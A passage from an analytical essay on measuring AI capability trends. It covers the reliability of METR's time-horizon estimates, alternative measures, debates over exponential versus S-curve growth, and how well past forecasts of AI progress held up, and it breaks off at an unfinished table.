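This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both horizons come from the same curve. Setting the probability in METR's formula to 80% gives (t/h)^β = 1/4, so the 50% horizon is always 4^(1/β) times the 80% one. If β stays the same from one system to the next, the two lines must be parallel. METR acknowledges that the data don't support estimating each horizon separately. It also notes that a system that gets better at hard tasks can, perversely, end up with a lower 80% horizon, because its curve becomes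 flatter.

A 50% success rate also combines tasks that a system does reliably with tasks that it consistently fails. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across METR's data, where a system's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. METR's curve would have implied only about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Retrying a failed task is therefore often pointless, but a user who has learned which tasks a system can do may succeed much more than 50% of the time.

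For work where mistakes have serious consequences, the relevant figure might be a 99% horizon, which nobody can measure with the present tasks. METR estimates that measuring it would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, with fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, even a perfect system could score no higher than 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

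### How precise the numbers are

In late 2025, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR (2026) reported in January that the enlarged task set narrowed the interval to between about 3 and 12 hours. It makes little sense to argue whether one system is 10% ahead of another when the uncertainty is this large.

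Changing the tasks also changed the measured horizons of the same systems. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that GPT-4 version's on the old tasks and 59 times as long on the new ones. METR attributes most changes of this kind to the new tasks and random variation, and a small part to a change of testing software.

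Errors in the human task times affect the doubling time less than they affect the individual horizons. If METR had hired people who were twice as slow, every task would have taken them twice as long and every horizon would be twice as long, but the doubling time would be the same. In a November blog post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much uncertainty about the human times matters. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

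The choice of tasks makes more difference. Progress since 2023 was about 20% faster on the enlarged set than on the old one. An error that grows with task length would also change the slope of the line, and METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The other 26 times are estimates. If they are too high, the newest systems' horizons are too long relative to those of older systems, and progress looks faster than it was.

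METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable when measured with the January 2026 tasks, because there are too few long tasks that the best systems fail. The formula still produces a number for a system that solves almost every task, but that number depends heavily on a handful of tasks.

### Whether equal distances mean equal progress

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the assumption with a curve that could rise quickly, slowly or not at all, and used the results to estimate how hard tasks of each length were for AI.

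Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A system that can do half of the 3-minute tasks therefore needs little improvement to do half of the 30-minute ones. Extending its horizon from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes much more improvement, although both increases are tenfold and cover the same distance on a logarithmic axis.

To check for overfitting, Nguyen and Fithian predicted results for groups of tasks they had left out of the fit. Their predictions did better than those from a version of METR's method on all 12 measures they used. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. The two methods nearly agree on the strongest systems, so the correction matters more for the earlier part of the trend than for the recent part. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons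 have grown exponentially.

Their method also gives each system an ability score that isn't based on minutes. After they adjusted the zero point and the size of a unit, these scores matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good chart of ability, labeled in minutes. This supports using it to follow the trend, but readers should be careful about taking a label such as "15 minutes" literally.

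The same problem could return with longer tasks. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising evenly beyond that. If month-long tasks turned out to be barely harder for AI than week-long ones, a small improvement would move the horizon from a week to a month. If they were much harder, the horizon would seem to stall while the systems kept improving.

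### A short doubling time with a modest improvement

Mertens and colleagues studied a much wider range of work than METR. They took more than 6,000 tasks from the US Labor Department's list of job tasks, selecting those where AI text could save time. GPT-5 wrote realistic examples of the tasks, and 41 language models answered them. Workers with experience in each occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant the answer was usable without edits and counted as a success.

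AI's success rate fell only slowly as tasks got longer. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a "rising tide", because AI improves on tasks of all lengths at once. In a "crashing wave", success drops sharply beyond a certain length, and as that length increases, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at a task to nearly always succeeding.

Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success on 90-minute tasks rose from 60% to just over 70%. The doubling time for task length was only 2.7 months, much shorter than METR's seven. Both figures come from the same fitted equation:

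log-odds of success = 0.438 + 0.411R − 0.308 log₁₀ t

Here R is the model's release date in years since the start of 2023, and t is the length of the task in minutes. A year of progress adds 0.411, and making a task ten times longer subtracts 0.308. The success rate stays constant if task length grows each year by a factor of 10^(0.411/0.308), or about 22. That is 4.4 doublings a year, or one every 2.7 months.

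The short doubling time is therefore mostly due to the small denominator. When Mertens and colleagues analysed METR's data in the same way, they found a slope of −1.08 instead of −0.308. The table below combines each slope with the same yearly gain of 0.411.

| | Slope of −0.308 | Slope of −1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 90-minute tasks after 15 months | from 60% to 71% | from 60% to 71% |
| Task length at 60% success after 15 months | from 1.5 to 70 hours | from 1.5 to 4.5 hours |
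| Doubling time | 2.7 months | 9.5 months |

A worker who gives the AI 90-minute tasks would notice no difference between the two columns, yet progress looks three and a half times as fast in the first. The contrast may be even larger, because the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons in Kwa and colleagues' results implies a slope of about −2 for a single system. At that slope, the doubling time would be around 17 months.

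Mertens and colleagues warn about this effect themselves. They point out that an almost flat curve that moves up very slightly would have an extremely short doubling time, and they prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. Their results for stricter standards show how much the choice matters:

| Standard for success | Doubling time of task length | Time for the failure rate to halve |
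|---|---|---|
| Usable without edits | 2.7 months | 2.2 to 2.8 years |
| As good as an average worker | 2.4 months | 2.3 to 3.1 years |
| Better than an average worker | 1.6 months | 3.2 to 4.5 years |

They describe progress as even faster at the higher standards. Doubling times were shorter at those standards, but failure rates fell more slowly, so the two measures rank the standards in opposite order.

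A single time horizon is also a poor summary when success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer. In the third quarter of 2025, the fitted success rate was about 60% on tasks of 70 hours, but reached 80% only on tasks of less than five minutes. By the same equation, the 50% horizon is about 30,000 times the 80% horizon, compared with four to six times in METR's data. Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant link between task length and success in about half of the 22 occupation groups, including legal work, so a time horizon for those groups would be meaningless.

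The reason the curve is so flat is less clear. The scoring may matter more than the kind of occupation or errors in the workers' estimates of task length. The models had to answer in at most 700 words, and someone who reads a short answer to a week-long problem may miss mistakes that an automatic test would catch, which would make long tasks look easier for AI than they are. Occupation can't be the whole explanation, because computing and mathematical jobs, the closest to METR's tasks, had a slope of only −0.29. Errors in the time estimates would also flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical error would have to be 5.5-fold to explain the difference from METR's results.

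### An index without natural units

Nguyen and Fithian describe the Epoch Capabilities Index as a major alternative to the time horizon. It combines many benchmarks into one scale, using a statistical method similar to theirs that estimates each AI system's ability and each test's difficulty together, much as Elo ratings are calculated from game results. When systems solve nearly all of one benchmark, harder ones can still separate them, so the index doesn't have to level off when scores on a single benchmark do.

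However, a point on the index has no meaning outside it. The zero and the size of a point are set by convention, as they are for temperature in degrees Celsius. One rise in the score can be twice as fast as another, but a system with twice the score is not twice as capable.

The index has risen roughly in a straight line for much of its history. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi thinks the line bends upwards once the chart includes Anthropic's unreleased systems. He grants that someone who looks only at public systems could argue that the pace has not changed, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate, based on Anthropic's internal data, that progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR cautions that the index covers tasks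 that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Outsiders can't fully verify the finding because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

A straight line on the index is compatible with exponential growth of the time horizon if the index rises linearly with the horizon's logarithm, as Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores do. The index plausibly does too, but their data don't test this. If it does, a line that becomes twice as steep would mean that the horizon's doubling time had halved.

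### Which claims depend on the unit

AI progress is exponential when measured by METR's time horizon, over the years METR measured, but not when the same progress is measured in ability scores or percentages. Human working time is arguably more than a convenient unit, since people's time costs money and longer tasks are worth more. However, one result in METR's list of limits doesn't fit this argument. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and an AI system's success.

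Claims about acceleration depend a little less on the unit. A line that bends upwards on an ability scale will also bend upwards on a logarithmic chart of the horizon, as long as difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of task length. Percentages are a poor guide to acceleration because they follow an S-curve, which speeds up and then slows down even when ability grows steadily. A shorter doubling time in one kind of work doesn't show that AI is improving faster there than in another unless success falls equally steeply with task length in both.

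The dates on which systems pass one another don't depend on the scale. Suppose a free system matches the best commercial one nine months after the commercial system's release. Converting their scores from minutes to logarithms or index points would change the gap between them at any moment, but the delay would still be nine months.

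## Whether a fast trend will continue

METR's time horizons have grown exponentially so far, but nothing can keep doubling forever, and people disagree about when the growth will slow. In early 2026, three researchers argued that growth was already slowing, but within weeks a new system far exceeded the ceiling their curve implied. The mistake was easy to make because an exponential and an S-curve look nearly the same until late in the S-curve's rise.

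### Two curves that start out the same

If a time horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every T months, its value after t months is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/T)

An S-curve with the same early growth and a ceiling of M is

h(t) = M / (1 + (M/h₀) × 2^(−t/T))

This is the logistic curve again, written in terms of doublings. The table starts from one hour, with a doubling time of six months.

| Month | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 64 hours | S-curve, ceiling 512 hours |
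|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 4 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 18 | 8 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| 24 | 16 | 12.8 | 15.5 |
| 36 | 64 | 32 | 57 |
| 48 | 256 | 51 | 171 |
| 60 | 1,024 | 60 | 341 |

The lower S-curve has its inflection point at month 36, where it is exactly half as high as the exponential. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in either direction, so even at that point a single measurement could be compatible with both curves.

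At month 18, the two S-curves differ by only 11%, although one ceiling is eight times as high as the other. METR says it did not fit a logistic curve to its own data partly because small differences in early values lead to very different ceiling estimates. It also says it has seen no sign of slowing. The lack of slowing is a good argument against a ceiling near the current level, but a much higher ceiling would not have caused visible slowing yet.

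A slowdown shows up in the doubling time before it is clear in the horizon. On an S-curve the doubling time lengthens to T/(1 − h/M), so with the 64-hour ceiling it rises from 6 months to 7.5 by month 24. Detecting this requires precise data. METR estimates the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, with a confidence interval from 107 to 161, so even a doubling time 23% longer than the estimate would fall within the interval.

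### The choice of starting year

Even people who agree that the growth is exponential can disagree about its speed, depending on which systems they include. In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three periods. Here each is used to extend a horizon of 12 hours:

| Systems included | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 44 hours | 159 hours |
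| Since 2023 | 131 days | 83 hours | 571 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 206 hours | 3,500 hours |

After two years, the horizon would be a working month at the slowest rate and almost two working years at the fastest. The three periods give different doubling times because growth has sped up since 2019; a steady rate would have given roughly the same doubling time in each. On a logarithmic axis the line bends upwards, whereas an approaching ceiling would bend it downwards. METR's older set of tasks shows the same pattern, with doubling times of 196, 165 and 109 days.

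The bend could mean that growth is super-exponential, that it sped up once around 2024, or that it is temporarily faster. A trend estimated over a short period shows a real change sooner, but it is based on fewer systems, so a lucky result affects it more. METR gives no confidence interval for the period since 2024. According to Infobae, METR also says in its November study of Anthropic that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look bigger than it was.

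Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) how the choice of growth rate affected her forecast. In January, she expected a horizon of about 24 hours at the end of 2026. The long-run rate gave a little under 20 hours, and she raised that slightly in case the recent rate was faster. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and she considered her forecast much too conservative.

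The value for Opus 4.6 is uncertain. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program, which had penalised steep curves and so made all of them slightly too flat. This made long tasks look a little easier for recent systems, which inflated their horizons (METR, 2026). The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20%, which equals about six weeks of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

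After the correction, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes. METR also tried other reasonable choices, and most of them lowered recent models' 50% horizons further. Leaving out publicly available tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR also tested changing the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell to 9 hours even though this improved its results, because the fitted curve no longer had to flatten to fit failures on very easy tasks.

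These choices affect the estimate for a single model more than they affect the trend. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, has a horizon of about 6 minutes on the newer tasks. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours 21 months later, which implies a doubling time of about 92 days. If it had reached only 7 hours 11 minutes, the doubling time would be about 103 days, still much shorter than the long-run 196 days.

Later measurements are closest to the middle of METR's three rates. Dror Poleg, who tracks METR's chart, puts the doubling time at about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023, using results up to April 2026. In November, METR released an update with longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can do tasks of about a working week and that the doubling time is now 3.6 months, or 110 days. Extrapolating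 from Opus 4.6 in February at METR's three rates gives about 25, 36 and 62 hours by Astra's release in September, and a 40-hour week is closest to the middle figure. This is only a rough check, because "about a work week" is a round figure from a second-hand report and the tasks had changed.

The Epoch Capabilities Index suggests a similar pace. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Epoch puts progress since late 2024 at 14 points a year, while OpenAI's own version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. Under this rule, the horizon would double every 130 days at Epoch's rate and every 111 days at OpenAI's. The agreement is reassuring, but it isn't independent evidence, because the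 rule comes from the systems METR tested.

### An S-curve with its inflection point in the past

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) make the most detailed case that METR's data might show the start of a plateau. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of the 15 systems that METR labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint.

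They fitted the curve by minimising the squared error in the horizon itself, while METR minimises the squared error in its logarithm. This choice largely determines the result. Suppose a curve misses both GPT-4 (5.4 minutes on METR's older tasks) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173 minutes) by 20%. The misses are about 1 and 35 minutes, so after squaring, the second counts about a thousand times as much as the first, whereas in logarithms they count the same. A fit in raw time therefore depends almost entirely on the last few systems and hardly at all on most of the years since 2019.

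These are the last five:

| System | Release | Horizon on the older tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 109 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 minutes |

The horizon rose by about 13 minutes a month, nearly in a straight line. Both the middle of an S-curve and any short piece of an exponential look like this. The five systems cover only 1.6 doublings, and halfway between the first and last, a straight line would be just 16 minutes above an exponential. That gap is much smaller than METR's interval for GPT-5 alone, which runs from 68 to 281 minutes.

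Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. They say the comparison isn't fair, because only the S-curve was fitted to minimise this kind of error. Their two-part exponential model also shows how little these scores mean. It includes something very close to METR's curve as a special case, so it should have been able to match that curve's score, but its error was 2,875 because they had fitted it to a different target.

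### The systems that came next

An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's values around June 2025 were just over 100 minutes, so the ceiling of the fitted curve must be a little over 200 minutes, or about three and a half hours.

One system was above that before the preprint appeared. In December 2025, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 289 minutes on the same older tasks, but Ge and colleagues' list of systems stops just short of it. The interval for Opus 4.5 was wide enough to include 200 minutes. Opus 4.6 was much harder to reconcile with the curve, since its horizon was 12 hours and even the bottom of the interval that Cotra quotes was 5.3 hours. (The newer tasks lengthened GPT-5's horizon by 55%, which is far too little to explain the gap.)

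Critics quickly rejected the S-curve. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) calls the preprint an example of "exponential blindness" and says that OpenAI and Anthropic released models on the same day that showed the exponential trend was "alive and well". But Opus 4.6 contradicted METR's long-run exponential as well as the S-curve. At the long-run rate, the horizon would have grown from 173 minutes in November to less than four hours in early February. Opus 4.6's horizon was about three times as long, which fitted only a faster trend.

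The forecast's failure is also only weak evidence against S-curves in general. It rules out a ceiling of three and a half hours on this kind of task, but growth could still level off at a much higher one, such as three and a half months.

### Several S-curves in a row

Ge and colleagues' other argument doesn't depend on the single curve. They suggest that AI progress combines separate technologies, each of which follows its own S-curve. In their model, a system's horizon is

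h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

where b is the ability of the basic language model and r is the benefit of training it to reason through a problem step by step, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Both b and r are S-curves, with fitted inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. On this account, basic models were already slowing down when reasoning took over, and the chart kept rising because one technology replaced the other as the source of growth.

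They back this up with a theorem about a simplified case, in which k S-curves of equal steepness are multiplied together and their inflection points are spaced evenly, at a distance α. Before the first inflection point, the product grows exponentially, like e^(kx), where x is time. After the last one, it levels off. In between it is approximately

exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

and its growth rate is k − x/α, which falls by one each time another component passes its inflection point. For example, three components that each double once a year produce a combined doubling time of four months. When one of them levels off it becomes six months, then twelve, and then growth stops.

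So the theorem shows how a series of S-curves can delay a plateau, but not how it could produce METR's data. The logarithm of a logistic curve always bends downwards, and so does any sum of such logarithms. In the simplified case the doubling time can therefore only get longer, whereas in METR's data it got shorter. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted avoids this problem because the "1 +" in the formula lets reasoning contribute almost nothing at first and then a great deal.

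That fitted model can also be tested. It stays close to METR's long-run exponential until about July 2026, when the horizon would have been about six and a half hours at the long-run rate, and then flattens. Both components would have been past their midpoints by then, so neither could double again, and their product could not grow fourfold. The model's ceiling is therefore below roughly 25 hours. If GPT-6 Astra can do a week's work, it has passed this ceiling too.

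Ge and colleagues might reply that they never made a forecast. They write that their goal is "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. They also admit that they tested their models only on the data used to fit them and that nobody has validated multiplying base ability by reasoning ability. These caveats are easier to defend than the stronger claim in their abstract, that the data does not support exponential growth. They still raise a useful question, which is whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will arrive before the gains from reasoning run out.

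### Alexander's rule for unexplained trends

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in May 2026 with *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve (or sigmoid), but objects to people who assume that the curve is bending just as they look at it. He gives two older examples of this mistake. For countries with falling birth rates, the United Nations repeatedly projected that the decline was about to slow, but it continued at the same pace. The International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* predicted year after year that new solar installations would level off, but they kept growing.

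The examples show that such forecasts can be wrong many times in a row, always in the same direction. But Alexander picked them because they had failed, so they can't show how often this happens. To find out, someone would have to choose a set of trends before knowing how they ended. One of his examples, the airspeed record, did level off. It rose through several generations of engines, each with its own limit, and stopped at about 3,500 km/h when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. Ge and colleagues describe AI progress in a very similar way.

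Alexander then asks what to expect of a trend whose causes are a mystery. His answer is Lindy's law, by which a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted already. The reasoning starts from the assumption that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. If it has lasted a years so far, the fraction of its life that has passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It will last at least r more years if that fraction is no greater than a/(a + r), and the probability of this is

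P = a/(a + r)

Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, so a is 7. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/9, and the chance that it ends sooner is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The chance that it lasts another seven years is one half. (He says that it should continue for seven years "on average", but seven is the median. The formula gives very long durations so much weight that the average is infinite.)

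The 22% depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander's own version of the rule measures a from the last time the trend changed shape, which METR's doubling times suggest was about 2024. With a = 2, the chance of another change within two years is 50%. The rule also counts a speed-up as a change, so neither figure is the probability of a slowdown.

It is also doubtful that we are observing the trend at a random moment, because people argue about a trend once it has become dramatic, which may happen at a particular stage. It is also unclear which growth rate would continue for another seven years. With a doubling time of 196 days, a 12-hour horizon would grow to about 50 years of human work, and with 89 days, to more than two million years. Under the rule, both are equally plausible, although the faster rate seems much harder to sustain.

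Gary Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written the same month, instead criticizes people who carelessly assume that a fast trend will continue. He calls this the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby may double its weight in four months, but it won't keep doubling at that rate until it leaves for college. Lindy's law handles this case fairly well. It gives even odds that the doubling will continue for another four months and about a 2% chance that it will last until age 18. A parent could make a better prediction, because parents know how babies grow. Alexander would agree, since he recommends the rule only for people who can't model the causes.

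### Modelling the causes instead

The causes of AI progress are partly known. Companies buy more computing power, find better algorithms, collect or create more training data and use AI to help with the research. Each of these has limits, and a forecast of which limit will apply, and when, can be checked much earlier than a forecast of the curve's shape.

Growth in cost is the easiest to reason about. At list prices, the coding agents used by a typical OpenAI researcher cost $2,400 a day in October 2026, up 62% from September, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). If the cost kept rising 62% a month, it would reach nearly $800,000 a day per researcher by October 2027, which no company would pay. This growth therefore has to slow soon. AI progress need not slow with it, because better models may do more per dollar.

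How long the recent acceleration can last depends partly on what is driving it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. If they are right, progress should slow when budgets stop growing so quickly. In a study of Anthropic, METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration there to the use of AI in research, though this estimate is very uncertain. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Research that AI speeds up could keep accelerating after spending levels off. The two findings may be compatible, since METR looked at a single company and inputs include more than computing power.

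Even this has limits if AI speeds up only part of the work. If AI did half of all research instantly and left the other half unchanged, research would go only twice as fast. In the Russian report, OpenAI's staff say the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra still came mostly from people. The speed-up could therefore stall at the tasks AI can't yet do, or continue as AI learns to do them.

Training data may limit some skills but not others. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for good results, has driven the gains in programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use for work such as choosing a research direction, where success is slow to confirm or hard to define. Marcus also expects difficulty with such work. A time horizon based on checkable tasks could keep doubling while progress on other work falls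 behind.

METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic in algorithms, computing power and data and saw nothing that would seriously slow progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because it changed its mind several times during the study. thezvi notes that Anthropic removed parts of the study, including the bottleneck analysis. He adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Understanding the causes of the trend helps, but even people who study them closely have been surprised within a few months.

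### What would count as slowing down

Alexander argues that anyone who says AI will never reach some level should either present a model of the causes or explain why Lindy's law doesn't apply. It is fair to ask the same of people who expect the trend to continue to a particular level. Otherwise, both sides can explain away almost any result. Someone who refits an S-curve after every release can always place a new ceiling a little above the latest system, and someone who expects exponential growth can blame a flat stretch on a test that has become too easy.

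That excuse might be correct, since METR's January tasks became too easy for the best systems, and the title of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues says AI capabilities are "getting harder to measure". A slowdown would be convincing if several systems in a row fell below the trend on tasks long enough to challenge them, and if other measures, such as the Epoch index, slowed at the same time.

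For a rough test, suppose the best horizon was 40 hours in September 2026. A year later, it should reach about 275 hours with a doubling time of 131 days, or 145 hours at the long-run rate of 196 days. If September 2026 was instead the inflection point of an S-curve that had been growing at the 131-day rate, the horizon would be only about 70 hours. Measurements can be off by a factor of two, so a year would be enough to tell 70 from 275, but not 70 from 145 with much confidence.

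The slower growth that Naam sees in real research would also count, if confirmed. He estimates the 80% horizon at OpenAI at about 16 minutes, 1/33 of the length implied by the index. If both horizons grew at the same pace, that gap would equal five doublings, or a delay of about 22 months.

OpenAI's success rates don't clearly support him. Between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete at the same success rate had more than doubled in seven months. But the mix of tasks may have changed, and two dates are too few to show whether growth is speeding up or slowing down.

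## Surveys and forecasting records on AI progress

Surveys and forecasting records partly support the idea that people underestimate AI progress. Experts, skilled forecasters and the public have all underestimated how well AI would do on tests, but some well-known forecasts were too high. Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate exponential growth, could explain the low forecasts if AI improves exponentially, but there is little direct evidence that it caused them.

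### What people thought machines could do in 2017

Meikle's 2018 dissertation, which included the experiment on growth rates from 10% to 500%, tried to connect the bias to AI. In September 2017, he asked 213 Americans on Mechanical Turk when machines would be able to do each of 12 tasks, or whether they already could. By his account, machines had already done four of them:

| Task | Year a machine did it | Median answer | Answered "never" |
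|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a human in an image-matching contest | 2015 | 2020 | 10% |
| Correctly identify types of cancer in patients | 2016 | 2030 | 15% |
| Beat a professional at poker | 2017 | 2020 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2017 | 2020 | 5% |

More than half of the participants therefore thought each of these was still to come. For four tasks that Meikle considered debatable, such as writing news articles that readers can't tell from human ones, the median answers were between 2025 and 2030. Another of the four was writing programs comparable to those of human programmers, which the median participant expected in 2030. Coding agents were popular commercial products by early 2026, so that answer looks a few years too late.

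No machine had done the last four tasks, so they could have revealed people who overestimated AI. But they included writing a blockbuster screenplay and founding a religion, which few people in 2017 would have believed a machine had done. The survey was therefore much better at detecting underestimates than overestimates.

Meikle's second study asked 388 people about the future and compared their answers with older surveys of AI researchers. He expected the public to give later dates than the experts. These are the median years by which each group saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of two milestones:

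| Milestone | Group | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine does most jobs as well as a typical human | Public | 2021 | 2040 | 2055 |
| | Experts | 2022 | 2045 | 2075 |
| Machine passes a one-hour Turing test | Public | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 |
| | Experts | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and decides whether it is a person. The public's dates were the same as the experts' or earlier, so the study didn't support his hypothesis. This was the dissertation's most direct test of whether ordinary people expect AI to improve too slowly. The comparison is rough, though, because the experts had answered between 2009 and 2013 and might have given earlier dates by 2017, and they might also have been wrong.

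### Old news and misjudged growth

People can expect a milestone too late because they don't know how far AI has come, or because they know but expect too little further growth. Participants in the first study saw no series of numbers or growth rate. A program called Libratus had beaten four poker professionals earlier that year, and someone who had missed the news could easily have answered "2020" even if they understood compound interest well.

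These two errors produce different patterns. Suppose AI's time horizon doubles every four months. One person understands the growth perfectly, but her information is eight months old. Another is up to date but perceives only half the doublings. The table shows how long each expects to wait for a given horizon.

| Doublings still needed | Correct wait | Information eight months old | Half the doublings perceived |
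|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 months | 8 months | 0 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| 4 | 16 months | 24 months | 32 months |
| 8 | 32 months | 40 months | 64 months |

The first person's forecasts are always eight months too late. The second person knows what AI can already do, but their forecasts are late by an amount that grows with the distance to the target. AI could already do the tasks in Meikle's table, so the late answers suggest outdated knowledge rather than misjudged growth.

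Meikle argues that people underestimated AI because they misjudge exponential growth, which may be part of the reason. Someone who last read about AI in 2012 might have guessed its state in 2017 by projecting the progress she remembered at too slow a rate. But he measured the bias and the beliefs about AI in separate samples. To show that the bias causes the beliefs, he would at least have needed to find that people who underestimate bank balances also give later dates for AI.

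Meikle and Bonner published a journal version of this research, *Unaware and Unaccepting*, in 2024. The University of Kansas press release *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* describes two experiments with several hundred Americans. The release's title makes a stronger causal claim than the dissertation's data could support. The release quotes Meikle saying that doubling a penny 64 times yields "more than 184 billion dollars". The correct amount is 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much. The error doesn't affect the experiments, but it shows how hard it is to notice a wrong answer when the numbers are this large.

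### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasts with a date and a number are better evidence than opinions about what AI can do, because researchers can check them later. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, to answer 172 questions, some of them about AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this result a probability of 2.3% and the domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). Both groups also underestimated progress on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

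The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025, the survey asked for forecasts of the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

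The test had only 15 problems, though, according to a note under the institute's post. The best systems had each solved one of them when the survey began, the forecast of 14% amounted to two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A system with a true success rate of 14% on such problems would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in 20. The question also counted the best score by any system, so there were several chances for a lucky high score. Earlier systems had solved three of the problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no system had solved before. The forecast was still too low, but the jump from 7% to 33% exaggerates how much AI had improved.

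Exponential growth bias is also an awkward fit for errors in forecasting percentage scores, which follow an S-curve. Someone who extends low early scores in a straight line will guess too low without misjudging exponential growth.

### Forecasts of the 80% time horizon

The time horizon is a better test of the bias because it has grown exponentially. The 80% horizon is the length of task that a system completes four times out of five. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the period began. Panelists also forecast when it would reach eight hours. The first and last rows below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The middle rows are calculated from the first.

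| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
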